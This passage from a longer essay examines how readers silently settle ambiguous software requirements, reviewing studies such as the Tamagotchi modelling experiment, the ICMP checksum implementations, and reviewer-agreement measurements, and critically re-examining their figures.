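|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that add no relevant information | "Non-empty sequence" in one line and "one or more characters" in the next, for the same idea |
| Silence | A feature of the problem that the text does not cover | No proper definition of a line, only a late remark |
| Overspecification | A feature of a possible solution instead of the problem | A special character to mark the end of the text, which only some computers of the time needed |
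| Contradiction | Two incompatible definitions of the same feature | Input that is first a stream of characters and then a sequence of words |
| Ambiguity | Words that allow at least two interpretations of a feature | The place where an error occurs |

The ambiguity comes from the rule that Goodenough and Gerhart added for long words. When the program reaches such a word, it must report an error, and its output must be correct up to "the point of an error". Goodenough and Gerhart did not define that point, and Colyer gives two places it could be. Suppose MAXPOS is 10 and the text is "an incomprehensible report".

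- If the point of the error is the last acceptable letter, the program prints "an" on one line and "incomprehe" on the next, then reports the error.
- If it is the end of the last acceptable word, the program prints only "an" and reports the error.

Both are sensible. A programmer who stores each word until it is complete will naturally produce the second, while one who prints letters as soon as he knows which line they belong on will produce the first. Either could write the code without realizing there was a choice. So the sentence Goodenough and Gerhart wrote to fill the gap Naur had left was itself incomplete, because it left this choice open.

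Meyer (2018), in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, describes this as a general pattern. Writers add explanations to remove every possible doubt, and each explanation creates new chances of confusion, which need more explanation. The case fits his description well, but it is a single small problem that he used to argue for mathematical specifications, and he did not test whether anybody had misread the text. Some of his criticisms are also disputable. One commenter on Colyer's post denied that there was a contradiction, because Goodenough and Gerhart wrote only that the input "can be viewed as" a sequence of words. The longer version was also an improvement, since it specified that a long word was an error.

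Meyer's solution was to write the problem in mathematics and translate the result back into English. His version is about twice as long as Naur's and half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. It settles where the error occurs by requiring the program to process the text up to and including the tenth letter of the long word, which is the first of the two readings. It also makes clear that the new-line character doesn't count toward the length of a line, which Naur's version left ambiguous.

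But Meyer replaced Naur's condition that each line be filled as far as possible with the condition that the number of new lines be minimal, and the two are not equivalent. Take the 12-character text "to be or not", and again let MAXPOS be 10. Under the ordinary reading of Naur's condition, the first line has to be "to be or", because "or" fits and "not" doesn't. Meyer's condition also allows a break after "to" or after "be", since each of these uses one new line and leaves no line longer than ten characters. Meyer may have wanted to allow all three breaks. A programmer who already knew Naur's version could easily take the new condition for a restatement of the old one, and a tester who expected "to be or" on the first line could reject a program that followed Meyer's wording.

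## What happens when people build a model or program from an ambiguous text

A reader may leave the grouping in the aircraft sentence open, but a programmer or an engineer drawing a state diagram has to choose one. A state diagram has boxes for the states a system can be in and arrows for the events that move it between them. The engineer also has to decide how long the alert lasts, which few readers would think about. If she writes the alert on an arrow, the alarm goes off once, when an aircraft becomes a threat. If she writes it inside a box, the alarm sounds for as long as the threat lasts. Because "raise an alert" allows both, Kamsties and colleagues drew one diagram of each kind in their paper on inspections.

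An engineer who builds a model or program from an ambiguous requirement has to choose a meaning, but if she has only one in mind, she may not notice that she is choosing. She puts the alert on the arrow because that is what the sentence means to her. Many authors recommend formal languages as the remedy for ambiguity, and engineers often report that translating requirements into one reveals defects. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing examined specifications that various people had written for a workshop in the 1980s. She concluded, without giving numbers, that formal languages help to find many of the deficiencies in informal requirements, but not all.

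### The Tamagotchi experiment

*An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages* (Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues, 2001) gave the first counts of what happens to ambiguities when people turn a text into a model. Students at the University of Kaiserslautern and the Technical University of Munich modelled a Tamagotchi, a pocket toy with a simulated chicken that its owner looks after. They worked in teams of two or three, each using a different modelling language. The students knew the principles behind the languages but had never used them, so they first spent four weeks learning and practising. They then had eight weeks to model the Tamagotchi, and each team put in at least 100 hours.

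Kamsties and colleagues report the size of the experiment inconsistently. They mention 17 students in one place and 19 (ten from Kaiserslautern and nine from Munich) in another. They also mention six teams, but list seven languages and results for seven teams. Seven is more likely, since 19 students would not fit into six teams of two or three.

The teams worked from a nine-page document with 42 requirements, most of them two or three sentences long. It contained 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts between requirements. The researchers wrote the document themselves and let the defects in as they wrote, because they had found that defects added to a finished text tend to clash with the rest of it. They compiled the list of defects from an intensive review and from the students' questions, so it includes only ambiguities that somebody eventually noticed. If everybody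 missed some others, the teams noticed an even smaller share than the results suggest.

One of the researchers' Tamagotchi examples shows the kind of choice a team had to make. The chicken is born, becomes a "Marutchi" after its first night, and "after 2 days" becomes a "Tamatchi". The two days could run from its birth or from its first change. To model this, a team has to start a timer at one event or the other. Kamsties and colleagues distinguished four main things that could happen to such a defect:

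- **Reported:** The team notices the problem and writes to the customer, played by the document's author, who sends an answer to that team only.
- **Self-resolved:** The team doesn't ask, but starts the timer at the event the customer had in mind.
- **Transformed:** The team doesn't ask and starts the timer at the other event, so the ambiguous sentence becomes a definite mistake.
- **Forwarded:** The defect is still in the model. For example, if the document omits what a button does, the model omits it too.

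Some defects also fell outside the model, for example when they concerned timing that the modeling language could not express. The researchers expected almost no ambiguities to be forwarded to the model, since a formal model is supposed to have one meaning. Presumably an ambiguity can survive where the model still relies on English, as in the label "set to defaults", which leaves open whether the whole toy or only the chicken returns to its starting state.

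At the end, the researchers went through the list of defects with each team and had the students demonstrate the model's behaviour in a simulator. They checked the models again after the course ended.

### Few questions, many correct guesses

University holidays shortened the schedule in Munich, so the teams there had no time to write reports and wait for answers. The Kaiserslautern teams could ask the customer questions throughout. The table shows the average share of the known defects that had each outcome.

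| | Ambiguities, Kaiserslautern | Omissions, Kaiserslautern | Ambiguities, Munich | Omissions, Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 14% | 39% | – | – |
| Correct in the model, with or without asking | 72% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Correct without asking (self-resolved) | 57% | 16% | – | – |
| Forwarded | 9% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Transformed | 20% | 4% | 37% | 13% |

On average, the Kaiserslautern teams reported only about 5 of the 38 ambiguities, although they had to build something from nearly every sentence. They did much better with omissions. If a document omits what happens when the owner presses a button, the diagram has a state with no arrow for that button, and the modelling software may flag the gap. An ambiguous sentence leaves no gap, because the team can draw an arrow from either reading.

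These findings are limited because the researchers counted only omissions that people can find without special knowledge of the product. They did not discuss conflicts because there were so few.

Omissions that nobody reported tended to remain, while unreported ambiguities tended to become definite statements, most of them right and some wrong. Kamsties and colleagues point out that the wrong ones are hard to find later. Customers are reluctant to read formal languages, and a simulator reveals a misreading only if somebody tries the affected behaviour. To find a timer that starts at the wrong event, for example, the customer would have to follow the simulated chicken through its first days and remember when it should change.

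A team can notice an ambiguity without reporting it. The team using the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a widely used set of diagram types, admitted in its final interview that it had asked only about issues it could not settle itself. It reported 2 omissions and settled 7 alone, while the two other Kaiserslautern teams with detailed models settled 1 and 3 alone. For ambiguities, its results were similar to those of the other teams. It reported 5 and settled 23 alone, while one of the other teams reported 8 and settled 20, and the other reported 5 and settled 23. Its habit of not reporting problems it could solve made a difference only for omissions, which suggests that it noticed few of the ambiguities it did not report. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single team.

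The interviews are more direct evidence. Kamsties and colleagues report that the teams often had not recognized the ambiguities, and conclude that people unconsciously resolve ambiguities more often than other defects. But they do not say in how many cases a team was unaware, so the 57% is an upper limit on the share that the teams settled correctly without noticing, and the 20% is roughly an upper limit on the share they misread without noticing.

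These results weaken the suggestion from the laboratory studies that a demanding task makes readers deal with ambiguity more thoroughly. Building a model is at least as demanding as the laboratory tasks, and the teams had weeks to do it. Readers may leave a phrase such as "after 2 days" open until they need a definite meaning, but the students needed one when they set the timer, and they still rarely noticed that the phrase had two meanings.

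### What the customer's answers were worth

The Kaiserslautern teams interpreted an average of 27 ambiguities correctly, and the Munich teams 21. Most of this difference came from asking the customer questions. By the paper's counts, the Kaiserslautern teams resolved about 22 ambiguities correctly on their own, almost the same number as the Munich teams, and about 5 more after asking the customer. The Munich teams misread an average of 14 ambiguities, compared with 7 for the Kaiserslautern teams.

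About five questions per team seem to have prevented most of the extra mistakes that the Munich teams made. If the questions had been about ambiguities picked at random, the answers would have prevented only two or three mistakes, because the teams would have guessed more than half of them correctly anyway. Kamsties and colleagues suggest this is because people are naturally good at resolving ambiguity, so they ask about the cases that really need an answer. If so, noticing a small share of the ambiguities can prevent more mistakes than that share suggests.

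However, each ambiguity that a Kaiserslautern team reported and resolved was also resolved without help by at least one Munich team. Kamsties and colleagues observed that one team could resolve an ambiguity without comment while another unconsciously misread it and a third asked about it. Whether someone asks about an ambiguity therefore depends on the reader as well as on the sentence.

The comparison between the sites was an accident of scheduling, and the evidence for it is weak. The two groups used different languages, and the Munich teams had less time. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. They print the probability as 0.495, apparently a misprint for 0.0495, but even the corrected value comes from an approximation that works poorly for six teams. Six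 teams can form two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 2 of these the groups separate as completely as they did in the experiment, once in each direction. The exact probability of such a difference arising by chance is therefore at least 10%.

### Nine percent and 72 percent

In their inspection paper, published the same year, Kamsties and colleagues reported that teams that built a model in the experiment detected 9% of the ambiguities, compared with 18 to 25% for reviewers using the inspection techniques that the paper proposes. But the teams interpreted 72% correctly, so Kamsties and colleagues concluded that there is no need to detect all ambiguities.

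Together, these figures mean that out of 100 ambiguities, builders notice about 9 and get about 72 right. Even if they get all 9 right, they must get at least 63 right without noticing the ambiguity. This may help explain why people don't learn to look for second readings. A builder who takes the first meaning that comes to mind will usually be right, and he won't find out which sentences he got right by luck. The other 28 ambiguities become mistakes or stay unresolved in the model, and the builder can't tell them from the 63.

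The 9% is hard to reconcile with the 14% in the paper on the experiment, and neither paper explains the difference. Perhaps the researchers counted differently. The Kaiserslautern teams also forwarded 9% of the ambiguities, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. With 14%, builders would still get at least 58 out of 100 right without noticing anything, so the conclusion would be much the same.

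The 72% needs more caution, because it comes only from the teams that could question the customer. The Munich figure was 55%, which is probably a better guide to what happens when a programmer works from a document whose author has left the project. Both figures also depend on the product. The Tamagotchi was already in the shops, and much of its behaviour follows from what people know about toys and chickens. Kamsties and colleagues expect unstated assumptions to be wrong more often in a more complex system. They also accept that their students are unlikely to represent professional engineers.

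A team's success rate does not determine how often two teams agree. Suppose two teams build parts that must work together, and each interprets 72% of the ambiguities correctly. If they misread the same ones, both are right about 72% of them. If they misread entirely different ones, both are right about only 44%, because each team's 28% of mistakes adds up to 56%.

The claim that there is no need to detect all ambiguities is true in that most of them do no harm. But people would have to know which ones are harmless to ignore them safely. Counting ambiguities also treats them all as equally important, so one that makes a chicken grow up a day late counts as much as one that keeps a pump from shutting off.

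### Seven ways to add up a message

Yen, Lévai and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation*, examined router code that 39 students in a graduate networking course had written from the 1981 standard for the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP). ICMP includes the rules behind the "ping" command, which sends a message to another computer and waits for an echo. Yen and colleagues expected the protocol to be easy to interpret because it is simple. When they sent each router a ping, 24 answered correctly. One program did not compile, and the other 14 had various errors.

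Some of the errors involved the checksum, a number the sender calculates from a message so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and detect damage. The standard defines it as a sum "of the ICMP message starting with the ICMP Type", but does not specify where the sum ends. Suppose a message has an 8-byte header followed by 56 bytes of data. One programmer adds up only the header, and another adds up all 64 bytes. Their checksums differ, so a computer that adds up all 64 bytes will reject a reply whose checksum covers only the header.

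Yen and colleagues found seven interpretations of this sentence in the students' programs. Some students added up part of the header, others included the data, and some used a fixed length such as 2, 8 or 36 bytes. In one interpretation, the program took the checksum from the incoming message and adjusted it for the parts that had changed. This kept whatever range the sender had used, so a student could write the program without deciding what the sentence meant.

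The seven interpretations may not all be cases of unconscious disambiguation. Yen and colleagues studied programs that had already been written, so they have no record of what the students noticed. It is hard to see how anyone could get 36 bytes from the wording, so a student who used that number may well have known that something was unclear and tried values until one seemed to work. Checksum errors appeared in only about 5 of the 14 faulty programs, while 8 had errors in one of the headers, some of which may have been ordinary programming mistakes. Yen and colleagues add that they do not mean to suggest experienced protocol developers would make similar mistakes.

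By the definitions in the Tamagotchi experiment, the missing end point is an omission, because fixing it means adding information rather than rephrasing the text. The teams in that experiment reported omissions far more often than ambiguities, but a student who assumes that "the ICMP message" means the header won't notice anything missing, because making that assumption feels the same as understanding the sentence.

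Yen and colleagues also built a program, SAGE, that translates each sentence of a standard into logical formulas and then into code. If a sentence yields several formulas, or none, SAGE flags it for a person to rewrite. An earlier version of the paper, by Yen, Lévai and colleagues (2020) under the same title, reports that 5 of the 87 sentences or fragments in the ICMP text needed rewriting for this reason. SAGE also found two groupings for the checksum sentence, but they were equivalent and did not concern where the sum ends.

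Six more sentences, all variants of one another, each yielded a single formula and passed without a warning. They allow an identifier in a message to be zero, but do not make clear whether this applies to the sender, the receiver or both. The permission was meant only for the sender, and the researchers discovered the problem when the generated code failed its tests. Building from the text revealed the second reading only because the researchers already knew how a correct program should behave. A programmer writing the first implementation of a new standard would have nothing to compare the program with.

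### Pronouns and passives

The experiments described so far used students and whole documents, which makes it hard to tell how much a particular wording matters. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) gave single sentences to 25 people, including 19 practitioners from six companies. Participants drew a domain model of each sentence, which is a diagram with a node for each thing the requirement mentions or implies and lines for the relationships between them.

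The sentences came from a real specification for software that processes data from the Mars Express spacecraft. The researchers adapted them so that one had no defect, one had a passive verb, one had an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both defects. After a practice round, each participant modelled all four in random order, with about ten minutes planned for each.

In the sentence with both defects, the software represents research objects in a certain format, and each object is "stored in a document database if it contains a CC license". Grammatically, "it" could refer to the object, the format or the database. Only the object makes sense, but a participant has to connect the license to something in the diagram. The passive verb "stored" also doesn't specify that the data processing unit does the storing.

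Writing guides warn against both the passive voice and ambiguous pronouns. Frattini and colleagues found that the passive voice had a minor effect on the diagrams people drew from the text, while ambiguous pronouns had a strong one, mainly by leading people to connect the wrong things.

In an earlier experiment with 15 students, Femmer and colleagues found that people who read passive requirements missed more relationships, though not more actors or objects. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024), by Frattini's group, reanalysed the data, accounting for the students' experience and for the fact that leaving out an object also means leaving out its relationships. The estimated effect of the passive became small, and the data were also compatible with no effect.

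The passive voice usually leaves out who does something, but readers can often infer this from the context. In another study, domain experts rated most passive requirements as unproblematic for this reason. An ambiguous pronoun, however, has several possible referents, and a reader who picks the wrong one draws an incorrect line in the model. Similarly, in the Tamagotchi experiment, ambiguities led to mistakes more often than omissions did.

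However, the comparison used only one sentence for each combination of defects, so the sentence with the pronoun may have been harder for some other reason. The participants also knew little about aeronautics or telemetry, and an engineer on the project might have known immediately what the pronoun referred to.

In the Tamagotchi experiment, the Kaiserslautern and Munich teams misread 20 to 37% of all ambiguities. Frattini and colleagues cite these percentages as the share of ambiguous pronouns that students resolved incorrectly, but the original paper by Kamsties and colleagues gives no separate figure for pronouns.

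Frattini and colleagues did not record whether participants noticed more than one candidate for "it". Someone who connected the license to the database may have considered the alternatives and chosen badly, or may never have thought of them. The participants had about ten minutes for sentences that averaged 18 words, much more time than Prideaux and Baker gave their students, but they spent it drawing a diagram, and nobody had told them to look for a second meaning.

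## What reviewers notice, and how often their readings differ

Reviewers look for defects, so they ought to catch more of the ambiguities that builders, who are trying to finish a program, resolve without noticing. Researchers have measured how well reviewers do this in two ways. Some count the ambiguities that reviewers report, which gives a noticing rate. Others ask several people to choose a reading of the same text and count how often their choices differ.

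The number of ambiguities reviewers report doesn't show how often their readings differ, or vice versa. If three reviewers read the aircraft sentence and report nothing, they may all have taken the narrow reading, or one may have taken the wide reading without anyone finding out. The review record would be the same in both cases. A careful reviewer may also report that "All persons have a unique national insurance number" has two readings, although nobody would ever build the absurd one. To learn how much unacknowledged ambiguity a document contains, we need to know how each reviewer read it, which a list of reported problems doesn't include.

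### How many ambiguities reviewers report

Kamsties and colleagues ran several experiments in which students at two German universities inspected requirements for ambiguity. A team of three reviewers who spent a total of 4.5 hours found 18% of the ambiguities with a general technique and 25% with one tailored to a particular kind of system.

The general technique combined a checklist of kinds of ambiguity with a task that made reviewers work out how the requirements affect one another. One example comes from the safety system of a nuclear power plant, where an operator can press a button to block an automatic signal. A later requirement reads "A manual block is permitted if and only if the pressure is below" a threshold. This could limit when the operator may press the button, or how long the block may last. If the pressure rises above the threshold after the operator has pressed the button,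 the block continues on the first reading and ends on the second. A reviewer who reads the later requirement by itself will probably miss the ambiguity, because it appears only when she connects the requirement with the button.

The percentages are for whole teams of three, and the paper does not report how much the members' findings overlapped, so the rate for one reviewer can only be given as a range. With the general technique, the average member found between 6%, if no two members reported the same ambiguity, and 18%, if all three reported exactly the same ones. With the tailored technique, the range is about 8% to 25%.

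Unlike most reviewers, these reviewers knew they were looking for ambiguity and had a description of the forms it takes. An ordinary reviewer, who also has to look for other defects, would probably find fewer ambiguities. But these reviewers were students, and an engineer who knows the product might spot ambiguities that they could not. Kamsties and colleagues left for later work the question of how many more ambiguities a meeting would bring out. A meeting might help, since a reviewer who explains a requirement in her own words can reveal a reading that her colleagues had not considered.

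### Whether reviewers notice the same things

Calculating the share of ambiguities that a team found requires a complete list of the ambiguities in the document, and readers disagree about what belongs on it. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) gave 17 graduate students 23 paragraphs of a United States health regulation that set out what an electronic health record system must do to be certified. The students were taking a course on privacy technology, policy and law. Nine described themselves as technologists, and the other eight were more interested in business or legal compliance. After a tutorial on six types of ambiguity, they had 50 minutes to note every ambiguity they found.

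The students found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each in 104 lines. More than half of these were cases of vagueness or incompleteness, which need not involve a second interpretation. For example, one paragraph lets "certain users" adjust notifications without specifying which users. Each student found an average of about 14 cases in which a word, phrase or reference has several distinct meanings.

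Massey and colleagues measured agreement among the students on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.316 on the number of ambiguities of each type, which counts as fair, but only 0.045 on whether a paragraph was free of ambiguity. All the students found something ambiguous in the paragraph on laboratory test results, and all but one did in the opening paragraph, but they agreed little about the other 21 paragraphs.

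Some of the variation probably came from the students' backgrounds. The policy group reported 4.4 times as many ambiguous words as the technologists, while the technologists reported 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness as the policy group. Massey and colleagues suggest that this reflects the students' training, since engineers learn to look for missing details in specifications.

Readers who knew the text well could still miss an ambiguity in it. One paragraph of the regulation requires the system to "terminate an electronic session after a predetermined time of inactivity". Massey and colleagues had gone through the regulation many times while preparing the study. They thought this sentence was incomplete or vague, because it gives no purpose that would help determine how long the time should be. One student noticed that "time" could also mean a time of day, in which case the system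 might have to end every session after closing time. This reading is unlikely, but the researchers had not thought of it.

Noticing an ambiguity also didn't always lead a student to object. For each paragraph, the students answered whether software engineers should be able to build software that complies with it. They said yes 216 times, and in 104 of these cases the student had marked an ambiguity in the paragraph as accidental. In a real review, such a reader might approve the requirement without mentioning the problem.

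Massey and colleagues deliberately left unacknowledged ambiguity out of their study. They did not ask the students what each paragraph meant, so two students who both called a paragraph clear may have understood it differently.

Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Interview Review*, studied an earlier stage, when analysts interview customers to find out what they want. The researchers paired up 42 students for 21 role-played interviews, in which a "customer" described an idea for a phone app to an "analyst". Afterwards, the analyst listened to a recording of the interview and marked where she had asked for clarification and where she now wished she had asked a question. A student who had played the customer in a different interview listened to the same recording and marked where he would have asked something.

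The interviews averaged about 16 ambiguities each. The analysts raised 32% of them during the interview, and the other 68% were found only in review. The analyst and the outside reviewer seldom marked the same ones. Only 5% of all the ambiguities appeared in both reviews, and the reviewer marked another 2% that the analyst had raised in the interview.

With so little overlap, the two of them probably missed many ambiguities. We can estimate how many the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. On average, an analyst found about 10.1 ambiguities across the interview and the review, while a reviewer found 7.6, of which 1.1 were also among the analyst's. The reviewer therefore caught about 11% of those the analyst found. If he also caught 11% of all the ambiguities, there were nearly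 70 in the interview, and the two students together found less than a quarter of them.

Spoletini and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it is only a rough guide. It assumes that an interview contains a fixed number of ambiguities and that finding one doesn't depend on whether somebody else found it. The first assumption is doubtful, because a curious listener can nearly always think of another question, and the students counted anything that would have made them ask one, including remarks that were too general or that contradicted something the customer had said earlier.

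The 68% also needs careful interpretation. An analyst in conversation has to think about the next question while the customer is still talking, but a reader of a document can stop at any sentence. The analysts' marks also recorded only the questions they had asked aloud, so an ambiguity that an analyst noticed but let pass did not count as found in the interview. The two universities in the study also differed widely, with 35% of the ambiguities coming out only in the interview at one and 8% at the other. Spoletini and colleagues think this may be because the first group's training had focused more on ambiguity. That group was also graded on the exercise, which may have made them more attentive.

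### When several people say what a requirement means

Reviewers can't report a disagreement that none of them has noticed. To find it, somebody has to ask several people what each requirement means and compare the answers. Kamsties and colleagues call this the most effective way to detect ambiguity by inspection, but they think it is practical only for small sets of requirements.

The rate of disagreement depends on how many people answer. Suppose three engineers write down what they take 100 requirements to mean. All three agree on 40, they give two interpretations of another 45, and each has a different interpretation of the remaining 15, so they disagree on 60. Two of these engineers, chosen at random, would differ on fewer. When three people produce two interpretations, one person disagrees with the other two, and a random pair includes that person two times out of three. The pair would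 therefore differ on about 30 of the 45 requirements with two interpretations and on all 15 with three, or about 45 in total. The third reader raises the number of visible differences from about 45 to 60, which illustrates why Berry and colleagues worried about an eleventh reader even after ten had agreed.

People who work on the project will probably disagree with each other less than outsiders do, because their background knowledge rules out some interpretations. They may also agree on a wrong interpretation, like the software engineers who assumed the minimum water level. Deciding whether two written interpretations mean the same thing also takes judgement, and a strict judge will find more differences than a lenient one.

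Written interpretations also don't show whether a reader noticed an ambiguity, because someone who saw two possible meanings may have written down only the more likely one. A count of differing interpretations therefore includes both acknowledged and unacknowledged ambiguity, in unknown proportions.

Chantree, Willis and colleagues, in *Detecting Dangerous Coordination Ambiguities Using Word Distribution*, separated the two by letting people report an ambiguity instead of choosing a reading. They took 138 phrases from requirements documents. In each phrase, "and" or "or" joins two items, and a nearby modifier could apply to both of them or only to the nearer one. For example, a "project manager and designer" could be a project manager and a project designer, or a project manager and a designer of some other kind. For each phrase, 17 judges picked one of the two readings or marked the phrase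 as ambiguous enough to cause a misunderstanding. The paper and Chantree's thesis give the votes for these examples:

| Phrase | Modifier | Applies to both items | Applies to the nearer item | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and Privacy Requirements | Requirements | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| project manager and designer | project | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| electrical characteristics and interfaces | electrical | 4 | 4 | 9 |

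Across all phrases, 41% of the judgements were for both items, 25% were for the nearer item only, and 34% were "ambiguous". The judges were academics who worked with computing, and some were experts in requirements or linguistics. They noticed ambiguity more readily than a reviewer normally would, probably because the questionnaire raised the possibility of ambiguity for every phrase.

Chantree and colleagues measured unacknowledged ambiguity by setting aside the judges who had marked a phrase as ambiguous and calculating what share of the others chose the minority reading. For "project manager and designer", that was 4 of 12 judges (33%). The average for all 138 phrases was 15.3%. At that rate, two judges who each thought a phrase was clear would differ about a quarter of the time, since either could have the minority reading (2 × 0.153 × 0.847 = 0.26). They would differ somewhat less often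 if most of the disagreement came from a few phrases.

Some of the 15.3% is probably carelessness. One hasty tick would explain why one of the 13 judges took the less popular reading of "Security and Privacy Requirements". When Chantree worked out how many judges he needed, he allowed for two careless votes per phrase. The judges also saw the phrases without their source documents, so they lacked clues that a reviewer would have had.

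### What the 57 percent is made of

The largest comparison of readings is in *Using Domain-specific Corpora for Improved Handling of Ambiguity in Requirements* (Ezzini, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2021). The researchers needed human judgements to test a program they had written to detect ambiguity. They collected 20 industrial documents containing 5,156 requirements, from seven fields that included medicine, defence and satellites. Two annotators from outside the team, both with expertise in linguistics, marked how they understood certain parts of the text. One had a master's degree in multilingualism and had done a three-month internship in requirements engineering. The other had a master's degree in IT quality management and a certificate in translation.

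The annotators looked at two kinds of sentence structure. One was the kind that Chantree studied, as in "the outage of LEO satellites and terminals". LEO (low-earth orbit) could describe the terminals as well as the satellites, although someone who knows the field would apply it only to the satellites. The other was a verb and a noun followed by a phrase that can attach to either. For example, a platform that lets administrators "categorize outages with discrete tags" may let them use tags to sort the outages, or let them sort the outages that already have tags.

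Ezzini and colleagues gave the annotators half a day of training on ambiguity in requirements and told them to choose a reading only if they were confident about it, and otherwise to mark the text as ambiguous. The annotators worked independently over six months. One spent about 130 hours and the other about 165, or roughly three minutes on each piece of text.

In their introduction, Ezzini and colleagues state that the annotators noticed an ambiguity or differed in about 57% of the requirements. The detailed results show that this is a percentage of segments, meaning the parts of requirements that contain one of the two structures. A long requirement can have several. The 2,980 segments divide as follows:

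| | "And" or "or" | Verb or noun attachment | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator marked it ambiguous | 370 (25%) | 278 (19%) | 648 (22%) |
| Both chose a reading, and the readings differed | 487 (32%) | 555 (38%) | 1,042 (35%) |
| Both chose the same reading | 649 (43%) | 641 (43%) | 1,290 (43%) |

The 57% consists of 22% acknowledged ambiguity and 35% unacknowledged ambiguity. The 35% is our most direct measurement of how often readers differ while each thinks the text is clear, because the annotators could have recorded doubt but did not. Ezzini and colleagues point out that a review team normally discusses only what somebody raises. If these two annotators had reviewed the documents together, they would have discussed 648 segments and passed over 1,042 on which they disagreed.

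The two annotators marked 38% of the segments that turned out to be ambiguous in either way, while the student inspection teams found 18 to 25% of the ambiguities. This doesn't show that the annotators were more perceptive, because they had to judge each segment in turn, whereas an inspector has to pick out the ambiguities from a whole document. The two percentages are also based on different lists of ambiguities.

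The annotators' confidence was a poor guide to whether they agreed. There were 2,332 segments that neither annotator marked as ambiguous, and the two chose different readings for 45% of these. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have differed on about 50%.

That result is bad enough to raise doubts about the 35%. Chantree's judges differed only about half as often when they thought a phrase was clear. Perhaps one annotator had a habit, such as attaching phrases to the nearest noun whenever the sentence allowed it, and the other did not. Hundreds of the differences would then reflect that habit more than the wording of the sentences. Ezzini and colleagues do not report how often each annotator chose each reading, so we can't check. With only two annotators, we also can't tell which was closer to how other readers would have understood the sentences.

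Neither annotator was an engineer on the projects, which may matter even more. A satellite engineer knows what LEO describes without thinking about grammar. The 35% is probably too high for people who know the field, and closer to the rate for an outside contractor or a new team member.

However, the annotators agreed well about which segments to mark as ambiguous, scoring 0.78 on a scale like the one Massey and colleagues used, against 0.37 for all their answers together. In the interview study, by contrast, the analyst and the reviewer noticed different things. The annotators had received the same training and had only two structures to look for, so it is not surprising that they noticed the same segments. A review team with uniform training may likewise gain little from an extra reviewer unless its members also compare their interpretations of each sentence.

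In some of the 648 segments counted as acknowledged, only one annotator saw the ambiguity and the other confidently chose a reading. Ezzini and colleagues had good reason to count these as acknowledged, since one person's doubt is enough to start a discussion. But the other annotator still disambiguated the text without noticing, so the 35% understates how often individual readers do this. Both annotators may also have missed an ambiguity in many of the 1,290 segments where they chose the same reading, and a third person might have disagreed with them.

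The 35% applies only to structures that often cause ambiguity, not to requirements in general. About 21% of the 5,156 requirements had a relevant "and" or "or", and about 26% had a phrase that could attach to a verb or a noun. The annotators read 1,042 segments differently, so at most about 20% of the requirements contained such a segment, and fewer if some contained several. But this counts only those two structures. The annotators did not look for ambiguous words or pronouns, or for gaps like the unspecified measure of the water level.

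## Whether unnoticed differences surface late and do harm

Two annotators interpreted about a third of the passages they compared in industrial requirements differently without noticing, yet companies regularly build working software from documents like these. Perhaps most such differences disappear before anyone writes the program, or they end up in the program but do little harm, or they do harm that people blame on something else.

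The usual view in requirements engineering is that unnoticed differences in interpretation do serious harm. An ambiguity stays hidden until testers or users run into it, and by then it is expensive to fix because people have built other things on the wrong reading. Kamsties and colleagues warn of "disastrous software failures". They add that two developers may read the same requirement differently and build separate components that each do what their developer intended but don't work together.

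### What supports the usual view

One argument is that defects cost more to fix when they are found late. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (2016), which Berry supervised, cites the software engineer Barry Boehm for the claim that a defect costs at least 14 times as much to fix in testing as during requirements work. That figure covers defects in general and doesn't show how many ambiguities become defects.

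Whether dealing with ambiguities early saves time depends on how many would otherwise become defects. Suppose a document contains 100 ambiguities, finding and rewriting each one early takes an hour, and repairing each resulting defect in testing takes 14 hours. Dealing with them all early takes 100 hours, so waiting takes less time only if seven or fewer become defects. The student teams in the Tamagotchi experiment misread 20 to 37% of the ambiguities, and at that rate the repairs would take 280 to 518 hours. If an industrial team misread only two, the repairs would take 28 hours.

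Another argument comes from surveys about why projects fail. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), the most often cited is the Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report. Its respondents blamed troubled projects mainly on a lack of user input and on incomplete or changing requirements. But a missing requirement is not an ambiguous one, and a requirement can change without ever being unclear. Critics have also pointed out that Standish judged success by how closely a project met its first estimates of cost, time and functionality, so a project could count as a failure just because the estimates were bad.

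A later survey with 228 respondents, *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), linked project failure to underspecified requirements, hidden requirements and poor communication with the customer. These problems are closer to ambiguity, but the links to failure are the respondents' own explanations. Some respondents gave poor communication with the customer as the cause of a problem, although the questionnaire listed it as a problem itself.

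Frattini (2024), in *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality*, argues that the number of interacting factors has hindered attempts to measure how poor requirements affect a project. He found 17 relevant factors and 11 interactions between them in interviews and issue reports from one company. To learn what ambiguity does, researchers therefore have to trace individual sentences and defects.

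### Waves in the tank

The pump rule that Parnas, Asmis and Madey reported shows how an unnoticed choice could do harm late. The pumps have to stop once the water has stayed above 100 meters for four seconds, which the engineers silently took to mean the minimum level. Suppose waves make the level swing smoothly between 99.9 and 102.1 meters once every two seconds. The four readings then give these results:

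| Reading | Level over any four seconds | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101 meters | Shut off |
| Median | 101 meters | Shut off |
| Root mean square | Just over 101 meters | Shut off |
| Minimum | 99.9 meters | Keep running |

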